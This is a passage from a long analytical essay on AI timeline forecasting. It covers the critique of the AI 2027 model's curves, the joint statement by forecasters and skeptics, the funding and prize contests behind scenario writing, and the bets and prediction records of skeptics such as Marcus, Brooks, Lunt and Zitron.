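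Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point. They say he mostly talked past them. For example, they had argued that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander answered that there was no reason for evolution to have made humans the best possible forecasters. But their claim was about people with training and tools, and their essay explicitly denies that biology sets the limit on human ability. They prefer moderated conversations, where each side can ask what the other means.

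They don't expect AI that improves itself to produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system and a better technical design can't remove them. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves such self-improvement.

By July 2026 that qualification had moved into the main argument. Narayanan said in his keynote that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from self-improving AI. In 2025 he and Kapoor had thought the field was nowhere near that point. Now he took seriously the companies that say they are racing toward self-improving AI, and asked his listeners to suppose that one succeeds within a year. He said an AI that builds its own successor might only be testing small adjustments automatically, or it might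 have replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. He treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that can transform the economy and superintelligence as four separate kinds of progress, none of which guarantees any of the others.

### Two curves with the same past

In June 2025, the computational physicist Titotal published a long critique of the code and assumptions in the model behind *AI 2027*'s dates. The model estimates when somebody will build a superhuman coder, defined here as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human.

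The forecast uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a task takes a skilled person and checks whether AIs can complete it. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes. The forecasters extended this horizon into the future until it reached the length they thought a superhuman coder would need. Lifland put that length at ten years, and his colleague put it at a month and a half.

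The model gives about 40% probability to a curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon starts at 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and so on. Infinitely many such doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although its median was 2035.

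Titotal acknowledges that the formula can be useful even though it eventually breaks down, since the forecasters needed it only for a limited period. He asks why they chose this shape. One of their reasons was that companies now release models sooner after training them. He showed that correcting for this would make recent progress look slower, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another reason was that going from one-week to one-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one hour to one week. Titotal doubts this, partly because AIs have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from.

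Titotal also found that the model assumes AI is already speeding up AI research. Run backward, it implies that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated a speedup of 3% to 30% from AI tools. A graph that the AI 2027 team shared widely didn't come from the model. Lifland said it was meant to give a rough sense of the forecast, and after comparing it with actual simulations he agreed that it wasn't representative. Titotal mistakenly accused the team of leaving a parameter out of its write-up, then found it in a table and apologized.

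His most general point is that very different curves can fit the same data. He fitted the 10%-faster type of curve to METR's measurements, letting the percentage vary, and then fitted a simpler accelerating curve, also with three adjustable numbers. The difference in fit was negligible, but the first curve predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the second predicted a horizon of a few months.

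It's easy to construct such a pair. Let *t* be the number of years since the start of 2025, and let both curves start at a horizon of 15 minutes. On curve A, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time, which gives 15 × (1 − 0.2*t*)^−6.58 minutes. Curve B is 15 × 2^(1.8*t* + 0.1*t*²) minutes, which also accelerates but never reaches infinity. Both curves are invented and are not METR's data.

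| Start of year | Curve A | Curve B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 9.4 seconds | 9.9 seconds |
| 2022 | 41 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 2024 | 4.5 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 2026 | 65 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 2027 | 7.2 hours | 4 hours |
| 2028 | 104 hours | 20 hours |
| 2029 | about 5 working years | 111 hours |
| 2030 | infinite | about 4 working months |

Up to 2025 the curves never differ by more than 6%, and nobody measures time horizons that precisely, so either curve would fit data up to then very well. Even in 2026 the gap is only 16%. By 2028 the curves differ by a factor of five, but curve A reaches infinity only two years later, so the data would distinguish them too late to give much early warning.

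Titotal ends with six curves, each with a plausible story about why progress should follow it. The two dates below are for the shorter and longer horizons that the forecasters required:

- each doubling takes 20% less time than the last: mid-2026 for both
- *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, with one forecaster's central estimates: mid-2026 or the end of 2026
- the fast pace of 2024–25 continues without speeding up: mid-2027 or mid-2029
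- titotal's simpler accelerating curve: mid-2029 or mid-2031
- METR's long-run trend continues: 2031 or 2035
- progress levels off when the horizon reaches ten hours: never

He endorses none of them and doesn't think they are equally likely. He also chose the ten-hour ceiling arbitrarily, because data from before a trend levels off can't show how high the plateau will be.

"I am not going to propose an alternate model," he writes, because his own would probably be very shaky too. He is confident about a few things, such as that AI won't improve explosively through software alone, but he finds it hard to turn them into yearly forecasts and thinks that doing so would make people overconfident. He has no objection to stories, and has written some himself, but he dislikes attaching a story to a weak model and presenting the result as rigorous research. *AI 2027* combines a story with a model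 and treats that as a strength, so his complaint applies to the project's design as well as its code.

### When a bad model is worse than none

In his reply to titotal, Lifland also said the team's timelines forecast was, unfortunately, still the best in the world. He first wrote that titotal's points wouldn't move their median much, then added that the changes resulting from them plausibly could. A reader asked which less shoddy models people should base their decisions on, if not this one. The question is fair because people who reject every explicit model still have to decide whether to save for retirement.

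A writer who works on AI governance and admires titotal's critique argued that keeping your job and changing nothing is also a bet, based on an unexamined assumption. He said most people do almost nothing about AI, so the few who overreact are the smaller problem. He considered saving a bit less for retirement or having children later reasonable hedges against a real chance of upheaval. He also thought that AI forecasting would never be as rigorous as physics, and that if AGI might be near, there may not be time to wait for better evidence.

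Another reader replied that people should act on a model they can't test against data only if it has exceptionally strong theoretical reasons behind it. He thought *AI 2027* could support the modest claim that nobody should dismiss AGI by 2027 out of hand, but couldn't justify moving a large share of charitable money, or of the world economy, into preparing for it. He worried most that people would use such forecasts to justify worsening relations with China. If so, a forecast that is wrong about AI could make a war more likely.

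A bad model can do more harm than having no model. For example, a foundation might have $10 million to divide between two programs, one useful only if AGI arrives by 2030 and the other useful only if it doesn't. Each million does one unit of good if spent on the right program and none otherwise. With no forecast, the foundation splits the money evenly and is certain of 5 units. If a model then estimates an 80% chance of AGI by 2030, the foundation puts everything into the first program. It can expect 8 units if the true chance is 80%, but only 2 if the true chance is 20%, which is 3 fewer than it would have gotten by splitting the money.

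In this example, the model only needs to put the chance on the right side of 50%. A true chance of 55% would still make the first program the better choice, which supports the governance writer's claim that flawed models can be useful. But titotal's six curves, with dates from 2026 to never, give no assurance that the model meets even that standard. The people most likely to go wrong are those who put everything into one program because of an impressive graph.

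### Does a robust plan need stories?

Titotal advises looking for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI and avoiding any that could backfire badly. The governance writer doubts that such plans exist in his field. Someone who expects AGI in a few years should perhaps join the current administration now, while someone who expects it in 30 years might do better to spend a decade gaining expertise. A compromise might work badly in both cases. In the budget example, splitting the money guarantees 5 units but rules out the 10 that the right choice would achieve.

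Even when a robust plan exists, somebody has to work out which futures it is robust to. At the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil sorted participants in the debate about AI and jobs into camps, including the excited, the alarmed and the patient, with Narayanan and Kapoor among the patient. Tawil then looked for policies that hold up across the scenarios these camps predict, and recommended better data, training programs, and wage insurance, which usually pays displaced workers part of the difference when their next job pays less. Wage insurance would help if AI eliminates some jobs and creates others, but if almost nobody has a next job, there are few new wages to top up. So it is robust to the patient camp's future, and probably to some of the alarmed camp's, but not to the one in *AI 2027*, where AIs surpass humans at every task.

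Titotal's six curves also describe a range of futures, but they give only dates. They could help a student decide whether a four-year degree will pay off, but they can't help a government judge whether displaced workers will find other jobs, because that depends on what employers, unions and lawmakers do after the AI arrives. For that kind of decision, his advice requires written scenarios, though a page on each might be enough and none needs a probability. A reader can therefore accept everything he says about the model and still want more scenarios from skeptics.

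Narayanan and Kapoor suggest managing with fewer scenarios by building resilience, the ability to respond to shocks that nobody foresaw. Narayanan's slides give a free press and equitable labor markets as examples of what to protect. These are useful in almost any future, so protecting them doesn't require listing possible futures first. But when money is limited and a government must choose between, say, protecting hospitals from cyberattacks and retraining office workers, it needs some idea of which shocks are coming and in what order.

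### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop that brought the two camps together. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended. Over two days, participants tried to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised that they couldn't.

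Carlini then drafted *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement that he, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor released in Asterisk in November 2025. They wrote that AI will be a normal technology until there is strong AGI, by which they mean AIs that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as top humans and can do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper. All six thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did when they wrote. They also thought AIs might beat the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029.

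The *AI 2027* team only barely agreed about strong AGI. By then their median forecasts ranged from 2030 to 2035, so they no longer expected the big changes in the next few years. Some of the agreement therefore exists because they changed their dates. The two sides also interpret benchmark scores differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI could beat every programmer on a coding benchmark and still be unable to replace a programmer, while *AI 2027* treats some of those benchmarks as important evidence that automated AI research is close.

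A skeptic who accepts the statement would write nearly the same scenario for 2027 and 2028 as a careful writer with short timelines. The disagreement starts around 2030. *AI 2027* predicts that someone will fix the remaining flaws in AI agents within ten years, and plausibly within five. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer, and think there will be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AIs for at least the next 50 years. Since they are willing to make a forecast that reaches 2075, they can hardly claim that 2035 is too far away to forecast.

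The statement also removes one obstacle to writing. A skeptic who won't branch off from *AI 2027* could open a story in early 2029, in a world that both camps have accepted. AIs have saturated the benchmarks, companies still don't trust them with important work, and a laboratory announces that its AI has designed its own successor. *AI 2027* implies that rapid change would follow. According to Narayanan's keynote, hospitals, courts and factories would still need a couple of decades to reorganize. A scenario that followed the laboratory and one hospital through to 2040 would have to show what stops the AI from speeding up the hospital. Alexander and Narayanan disagree most on this point, and it would be much easier to argue about if someone had written down, year by year, who was causing the delay.

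## Who has the motive, the money and the time

Narayanan, Kapoor and titotal all gave principled reasons for what they won't write. In the notes to his own scenario, titotal also suggests a more mundane explanation, that people who expect AGI soon write because they stand to make money or fear an apocalypse, while people who doubt AI's abilities have little incentive to write about it in depth. He asks readers to support the skeptics they can find.

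The same notes recommend four skeptical outlets, including Marcus's newsletter and *AI Snake Oil*, the newsletter of Narayanan and Kapoor. All four publish a lot, so some people have an incentive to write skeptical commentary, but skeptics with time and readers seldom write scenarios. They may feel less urgency, have the wrong kind of funding, find no prizes for such work, or expect a future that makes a poor story. No study seems to have tested any of these explanations, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

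### Something to warn about

Someone who expects upheaval within five years has a reason to warn people now, and a story makes a warning vivid. The AI Futures Project makes this case to donors. Its page on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, is titled *AI Futures Project* (2025) and says that society isn't ready for AGI and that many influential people barely pay attention to it. A later appeal on another donation site, also called *AI Futures Project*, says the world isn't ready for such a radical transformation.

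The group also measures its success partly by whom it reaches. On Manifund, it reported about a million visitors to *AI 2027*, about 35 tabletop exercises, and two people who had changed their career plans because of an exercise. Skeptics who think 2035 will look much like today have less to ask of officials this year.

If urgency is the explanation, skeptics who are afraid of something should write scenarios too. Titotal did. He says he wrote his story mostly to illustrate a fear that people will rely on AI for work it can't do. (He also meant it as entertainment, and as pushback against other scary stories.)

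A lack of urgency is a much weaker explanation for the shortage of investment-bust scenarios. Anyone who expects a crash next year has good reason to hurry, because a warning to people with pensions in technology shares is useless after the crash. Narayanan and Kapoor do not fit the explanation well either, because their call for resilience gives them a reason to persuade people quickly, yet they make it in essays rather than scenarios.

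Urgent work can also keep a group from writing the slower scenarios it is interested in. In spring 2025 the AI Futures Project listed possible activities and estimated the chance that each would become a priority, occupying at least one full-time person. The group was especially excited about a new ending to *AI 2027* with longer timelines, to show that it wasn't confident of AGI by 2027 or soon after. But it gave new endings of this sort only a 25–50% chance. It gave a 50–75% chance to an ending in which the US government responds wisely to AGI, along with a policy playbook. The group's next long scenario, *AI 2040*, was a recommendation to governments.

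### Grants, salaries and subscriptions

The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. The fund's 2025 round distributed money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on the advice of twelve evaluators. Tallinn and the evaluators settled on $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, the largest sum listed in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The three evaluators who concentrated on fairness recommended nothing for the project.

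Of the $2,035,000, the fund had already awarded $95,000 and would pay $500,000 only if other donors matched it. The remaining $1.44 million is the figure the group reported in September 2025, when it also reported $3.05 million from private donors. The total of $4.49 million supports a team that now has seven members.

The Centre for Future Generations, whose scenarios include one in which AI progress disappoints, also relies on philanthropy. Its *Funding principles* page says that seed money from two foundations, Dreamery and Tanka, covers its baseline costs for five years, and that it doesn't accept primary funding from governments or corporations. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the center reports that it spent €7.28 million, about €1.7 million more than its income, and drew the difference from reserves. That spending also covered work on brain technology, biotechnology and climate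 intervention, so the AI scenarios probably cost a small part of it.

Both organizations can pay people for months before they publish anything. Universities, by contrast, mostly promote people for peer-reviewed papers, and a scenario set in 2035 is unlikely to count for much. A newsletter writer has to send something regularly, and every model release or earnings report supplies a subject. If the writer stops publishing for half a year to work on a scenario, subscribers will leave. At $70 a year, a newsletter would need about 64,000 paying subscribers to bring in $4.49 million. One writer can live on far less, but couldn't easily run 25 tabletop exercises alone.

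If funding is the explanation, long scenarios with supplements should come from groups with grants, whatever their authors think about AI. The Centre for Future Generations fits this prediction. Its funders didn't require a particular view of AI's speed, and the center wrote about several. Some of its support even came from the AI 2027 side. In *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Alexander announced $30,000 for Bengusu Ozcan, whose team at the center writes scenarios and explains them to EU policymakers. He said the American reception of *AI 2027* had encouraged the grant.

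The timing is a problem for this explanation. The AI Futures Project reported its $4.49 million five months after *AI 2027* came out, so that money didn't pay for writing it. The scenario probably helped raise the money. One donor on Manifund liked having something to share and discuss with friends, family and colleagues. Few people would say that about a critique of a forecasting model. Another donor, the AI researcher Neel Nanda, expected slower progress than *AI 2027* but still found the scenario scarily plausible and very useful for making his own thoughts concrete.

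Money doesn't explain the individual writers very well either. Nanda mentioned Kokotajlo's reputation as a whistleblower who tried to walk away from a large sum, which suggests he isn't motivated by profit. Among the skeptics, Zitron earns money from a newsletter about the AI bubble and has written scenarios anyway. Titotal has a job outside AI and wrote his scenario without a grant, though the lack of funding might explain why it has no exercises or supplements behind it.

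### What the prizes asked for

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, ran a contest for hopeful stories about AI. FLI's *Worldbuilding competition* sets the stories in 2045, when AGI has existed for at least five years, technology is advancing rapidly, AI is transforming one sector after another, and there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes. Entrants had to submit a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one data point for each year, two short stories about a day in 2045, answers to a set of questions, and a piece of art, music or video.

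The Future of Life Institute (FLI) worldbuilding contest drew 144 teams. FLI advertised $100,000 in prizes, although those listed in *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* add up to at most $70,000. Researchers from two Cambridge centers won a second prize, according to *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). So university researchers will write a dated scenario if somebody asks for one and offers a prize, which weakens the idea that academic careers rule it out.

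The rules excluded a capability plateau and left little room for slow diffusion. The closest thing to it may be *Hall of Mirrors*, a third-place entry. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, AGI exists but has little practical effect, while narrow AI, built for particular tasks, completely remakes the world. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner, himself a finalist, saw strong pessimism about society's leading institutions.

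Many readers who commented on the contest's launch thought the required future was too slow. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and another called the scenario "no takeoff at all". Someone partly responsible for the rules replied that they wanted a world that was interesting, but not too interesting.

Another reader worried that entrants would get their happy endings by choosing convenient values for things nobody controls, such as how fast AI takes off. If people had written optimistic stories about Covid in January 2020, the reader said, they would have made the virus less infectious and the vaccines better. FLI's rules fixed some of these values in advance, so a team that thought AI progress would stall couldn't submit a scenario about that future, however hopeful the team was about it.

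Two other contests did welcome skeptics. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes to anyone who changed its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%. The fund would pay $1.5 million for an analysis that moved the estimate below 3% or above 75%.

By one measure the skeptics had the easier task. An argument that AGI was far off had to lower its probability from 20% to 3%, which cuts the odds by a factor of eight, from 1:4 to about 1:32. An argument for short timelines had to raise the probability to 75%, which increases the odds by a factor of twelve, to 3:1. There was also a $500,000 prize for lowering the chance of AGI by 2100 from 60% to 30%, and no matching prize for raising it.

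Beckstead said one purpose of the prize was to test a claim people sometimes make, that experts could easily explain what is wrong with speculation about AI but can't be bothered. Entrants would have had to persuade a fund already committed to the subject, so the fund arranged for a panel of outside forecasters to review some of the entries and award any prizes the fund had wrongly withheld. Then FTX went bankrupt, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay anyone, so the test of what skeptics would write for a million dollars was never finished.

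Open Philanthropy (2023), a large funder of work on AI risk, described its contest as a successor with much smaller prizes. Entrants could estimate either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability that AGI, if it came by 2070, would lead to an existential catastrophe. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs. The judges' own estimates for AGI by 2043 ran from about 10% to about 45%, so there was room to move them down. The funder warned that it would find essays over 5,000 words harder to engage with.

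*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that the contest received 135 submissions and awarded $225,000 to six of them. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. They reasoned that people who expect to be far richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so interest rates would already be high if markets expected transformative AI soon. Most of the other winners argued that some danger from AI was smaller than people feared.

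Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose tournament on existential risk it considered the best recent challenge to its view of AI. It had also recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research, more than the AI Futures Project reported in 2025. People who worry about AI do pay for disagreement, at least when it comes as a forecast or an argument.

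For AI Pathways, which supporters of slower AI sometimes cite, the Foresight Institute had two authors interview experts and write two scenarios. In one, powerful tools with little ability to act on their own deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. In the other, decentralized and defensive technologies drive progress. The institute presents neither scenario as a plateau. It didn't hold a scenario contest, but it offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on related questions at the forecasting site Metaculus.

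| Sponsor | What earned a prize | Money on offer | Could an entrant argue for a plateau? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute, 2022 | a dated, hopeful world with AGI | $100,000 advertised | no |
| Future Fund, 2022 | an analysis that changed its probabilities | $15,000 to $1.5 million per prize, probably never paid | yes |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | an essay on AGI's timing or danger | $225,000 for six essays | yes |
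| Foresight Institute | comments on forecasting questions | $5,000 for eight people | in comments only |

The one contest that required a dated story did not allow scenarios in which AI progress plateaued, and the two that welcomed skeptics paid for arguments. This roughly fits the idea that people write what others pay for. But the AI Futures Project's call accepted scenarios of any kind, and few skeptics answered it. The $2,500 on offer may have been too little. However, FLI's listed prizes came to less than $500 per team, and its teams still wrote long timelines, perhaps as much because of a template and a deadline as because of the money.

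### A plot and an ending

A rapid takeoff gives a writer a plot, such as the leak, the committee vote and the two endings of *AI 2027*. Factories reorganized around electricity gradually, and no committee could have stopped the change. A writer who expects AI to spread that way has to find events that matter to readers, and then a reason to end the story.

If this is what holds skeptics back, those who do write stories should be tempted to add a catastrophe. Titotal's story opens with a badly designed apartment building, a fitting start for a future of mediocre AI. It ends with a nuclear war, after an AI warning system mistakes escaped balloons for missiles. He says he very much doubts things will get anywhere near that bad. He also warns that stories are poor at expressing uncertainty, because the writer has to pick one outcome.

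Scenarios of gradual change also take more research to write. Titotal chose architecture because it sounds easy to automate but isn't, and he took the details from online discussions of what architects do. He still tells readers not to expect much accuracy. A story about AI spreading slowly would need similar research on nurses, judges and insurance adjusters, while *AI 2027* mostly needed people who understood AI companies.

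A market crash is the clearest exception, because it has a plot, with a boom, ignored warnings, a sudden collapse and then lawsuits. Michael Lewis's *The Big Short*, about mortgage bonds, was a bestseller, and Zitron can use the same elements in his pieces on the AI bubble. So a poor plot can't be why bust scenarios are scarce, to the extent that they are.

Slow change can make a good story, though it may need help. Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future*, about decades of climate policy, spends a lot of time with officials and central bankers, but it opens with a heat wave that kills millions. FLI's format helps in another way, because the writer has to list two events for every year, including the quiet ones. For example, an insurer might refuse in 2031 to cover scans that no radiologist has signed, and in 2033 the first hospital to dismiss its radiologists might hire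 half of them back. Neither event is very dramatic, but a reader could argue with both, and a short story about one radiologist's day in 2045 could show where they led without needing a climax.

Narayanan and Kapoor are the hardest case for all four explanations. They have university careers and a large readership, yet they still decline to write scenarios. They expect the kind of future that is hardest to turn into a plot, so their behavior fits their stated principle and the story-form explanation equally well. If they turned down a well-paid commission that came with FLI's template, the principle would be the better explanation.

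## What skeptics bet on and predict, and how it has turned out

Several skeptics who won't write scenarios have instead bet on claims or published predictions with dates. Enough of those dates have passed to compare some of their records with that of the *AI 2027* team.

### What a bet commits people to

Suppose you bet $10 against someone else's $1 that an AI will pass some test by the end of 2027. If the chance of that is *p*, your average result is *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 10 dollars, which is zero when *p* is 10/11, or about 91%. If you care only about the money, the bet makes sense only if you think the chance is above 91%. The other person risks $1 to win $10, so they only have to think the chance is below 91%. They could think the AI will probably pass and still be right to accept. Offering these odds therefore reveals much more about a person's forecast than accepting them does.

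A bet against AGI by some date commits the skeptic to even less. A skeptic who bets that nobody will have built AGI by the end of 2029 wins if AI systems stop improving, if investors withdraw, if the US and China agree to a pause, if a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips, or if somebody builds AGI in February 2030. The skeptic can win without knowing which of these will happen, though a pension fund or an education ministry would want to prepare very differently for each.

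Some believers have the opposite problem, because a person who expects AI to kill everyone has no use for the winnings. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got around this by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the group that became MIRI, $100 up front. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. Ignoring interest, those terms are fair at a 50% chance that AI ends the world by then, so Caplan has committed himself only to the view that the world will probably still exist.

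### Marcus against Musk and Brundage

In 2022, Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI didn't exist by 2029. Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 and, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, proposed five tests for AI: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form computers can check. Musk would win if AI passed at least three. Other people added money until the offer reached $500,000, but Musk didn't take it. In 2024 he said that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against that claim, and would very probably have won, but Musk didn't take that bet either.

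An unaccepted offer to bet is weak evidence. Musk may have doubted his own forecast, or he may have thought a million dollars wasn't worth the bother. Marcus could also expect Musk to ignore the offer, so he risked less than it seemed.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, did agree to a bet. It covers ten tasks and runs to the end of 2027. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. At those ten-to-one stakes, Brundage would need to be 91% sure of winning to expect to break even on the money alone. He might have accepted with less confidence, since the money goes to charity and both men get publicity.

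Three of the ten tasks are to write Pulitzer-quality books, write Oscar-quality screenplays, and make Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, all with little or no human help. If AI failed only at those three, Marcus would still win. AI would by then be able to follow films and novels, master new video games within hours, write accurate biographies and legal briefs, produce large bug-free programs, and formalize any proof in the mathematical literature. Many lawyers and programmers might be looking for other work, so his win would be weak evidence that AI had disappointed.

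### Older bets and lost ones

The best-known bet of this kind dates from 2002, when Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $10,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The test, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, asks whether people can tell a machine from a human in conversation. Under the demanding rules the two men set, three judges each interview the computer and three human volunteers for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer has to fool at least two judges and be ranked at least as human as most of the volunteers.

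The bet is still undecided. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a character, took the AI for the human 73% of the time. That result counts against Kapor, though a judge has far more chances to identify a machine in two hours. If he loses, that won't disprove the view that hospitals and courts will take decades to change, because the bet is about conversation.

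Other skeptics have already lost bets about contests. A software engineer who shares some of the doubts about near-term AGI wrote that he had lost several. In one, he bet that no AI would win a gold medal before 2027 at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students, and he lost well over a year before the deadline. He said the experience left him wary of lists of things AI can't do yet. Someone more skeptical replied that he was looking at the wrong kind of prediction, because optimists had often been right about games and narrow tests but "dead wrong" about useful work such as driving cars or replacing people on assembly lines. "Dead wrong" is too strong, since driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they arrived years later than many companies had promised.

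The exchange suggests why bets could make skeptics look worse than they are. Contests are easy to bet on because they have dates, rules and results, and they are also where AI has improved fastest. Work such as running a hospital ward has no equivalent contest. One skeptic has tried to make a broader bet, offering to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 about AI, according to a reader who quoted the offer at Astral Codex Ten. The skeptic reasoned that Alexander's own circle believes people predict better when money is at stake.

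### Brooks and Lunt

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept the longest public record. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, which he has done so far. Each prediction gives a date by which something will happen, a date before which it won't, or the verdict "not in my lifetime". For example, he expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040, and a robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048.

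A "no earlier than" prediction is unusually easy to disprove, because one early success, such as a working robot dog next year, would be enough. It can also come true in ways its author didn't foresee. Brooks predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on the next big thing in AI after deep learning, and that somebody was already working on it. Generative AI took off around the start of that window, and the research paper behind it dates from 2017. He got the timing right without naming the technology. Together his dates give a rough outline of a slow future, but he doesn't explain how one event leads to another, which a scenario would have to do.

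*My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) answered *AI 2027* with about twenty bullet points. Lunt wrote them because he realized that gloating at Christmas 2027 wouldn't count unless he had published his predictions first. He predicts that by the end of 2027, AI won't be meaningfully improving itself or outperforming most programmers, nobody will sell a car that never needs its owner to drive, and useful humanoid robots won't exist outside demonstrations. He also predicts that the market for AI companions will at least double.

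Lunt reasons that language models have improved greatly at shallow thinking, which covers recall and step-by-step logic, but hardly at all at deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind finds new and useful connections. He attributes this to their design. Information passes through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3) to produce one word or part of a word, and the model loses most of its intermediate work before the next pass. He compares this to solving a hard problem while someone wipes your memory every ten seconds, leaving you only the words you have written down. If he is right, progress will require a different kind of model, which he doesn't expect within two years.

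Some of Lunt's predictions are easier to score than others. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will be able to make games of 2025 quality in a single month by July 2027, and Lunt's prediction that it won't is easy to check. His prediction that "nothing particularly scary happens" is harder to score because it depends on what counts as scary. He also expects people to broadly acknowledge by the end of 2027 that language models have reached a plateau, but they hadn't by autumn 2026. Richard Hanania, a political commentator who doubts that AI is changing much, wrote in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted very fast improvement had clearly been correct.

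Lunt admits that his predictions are subjective intuition and says the *AI 2027* forecasts are too, only better presented. For example, *AI 2027* estimates how long human researchers would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. It gives a 15% chance to no time at all, 25% to two years, and 30% to each of two cases that take five years. Leaving out the zero, that averages about four years. Lunt checked where the percentages and the years came from and found that they were guesses. Since neither side has much more than judgment, he thinks the fair test is to wait and see.

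The 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI* also predicts, in its full title, that AGI will still not be imminent. On that date, people who share a definition of AGI may be able to agree on whether it exists. Whether it is imminent will be as controversial then as it is now, unless it has already arrived.

### Luu's audit of Zitron

In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu checked the predictions of Zitron, whom he calls the most widely cited AI skeptic he has seen. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without steering it toward right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He discarded items he thought ChatGPT had misread, predictions that no event could disprove, and those that were almost bound to come true. He scored only the predictions that had come due and found that they had generally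 failed.

Some of the misses are large. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta a dying company and said that it, Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. According to Luu, Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026, and the other two were also growing fast. Zitron said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini app was so unrealistic that the chief executive deserved to lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. The blogger Michael Tsai quotes two more items from Luu's list in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (2026). Zitron thought Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, couldn't plausibly sell for even $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. He also said the AI bubble would pop by the second quarter of 2026 at the latest, but that quarter ended without a crash.

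The exclusions matter because a long list of safe predictions can hide a bad record. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if it did, 0 if it didn't). Zero is perfect, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25. A pundit who makes ten bold predictions at 99% confidence and gets them all wrong scores about 0.98, which is nearly as bad as possible. Adding 90 correct predictions at 99.99%, such as "a company losing money will either raise more or fail", lowers the average to about 0.1, which looks like skill.

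Luu applied this rule even where it helped Zitron. A Reddit post had counted Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months as a failure. Luu read the original and found that Zitron had predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction hadn't failed, but Luu left it out because it had almost no content.

Luu's audit has weaknesses. ChatGPT's selection isn't a random sample, and Luu, who is openly contemptuous of Zitron's reasoning, scored the results alone. He says the post almost certainly contains errors, and he changed one item after a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably meant GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5. But it would take very biased selection to produce misses on this scale, and readers can check figures such as Meta's revenue themselves.

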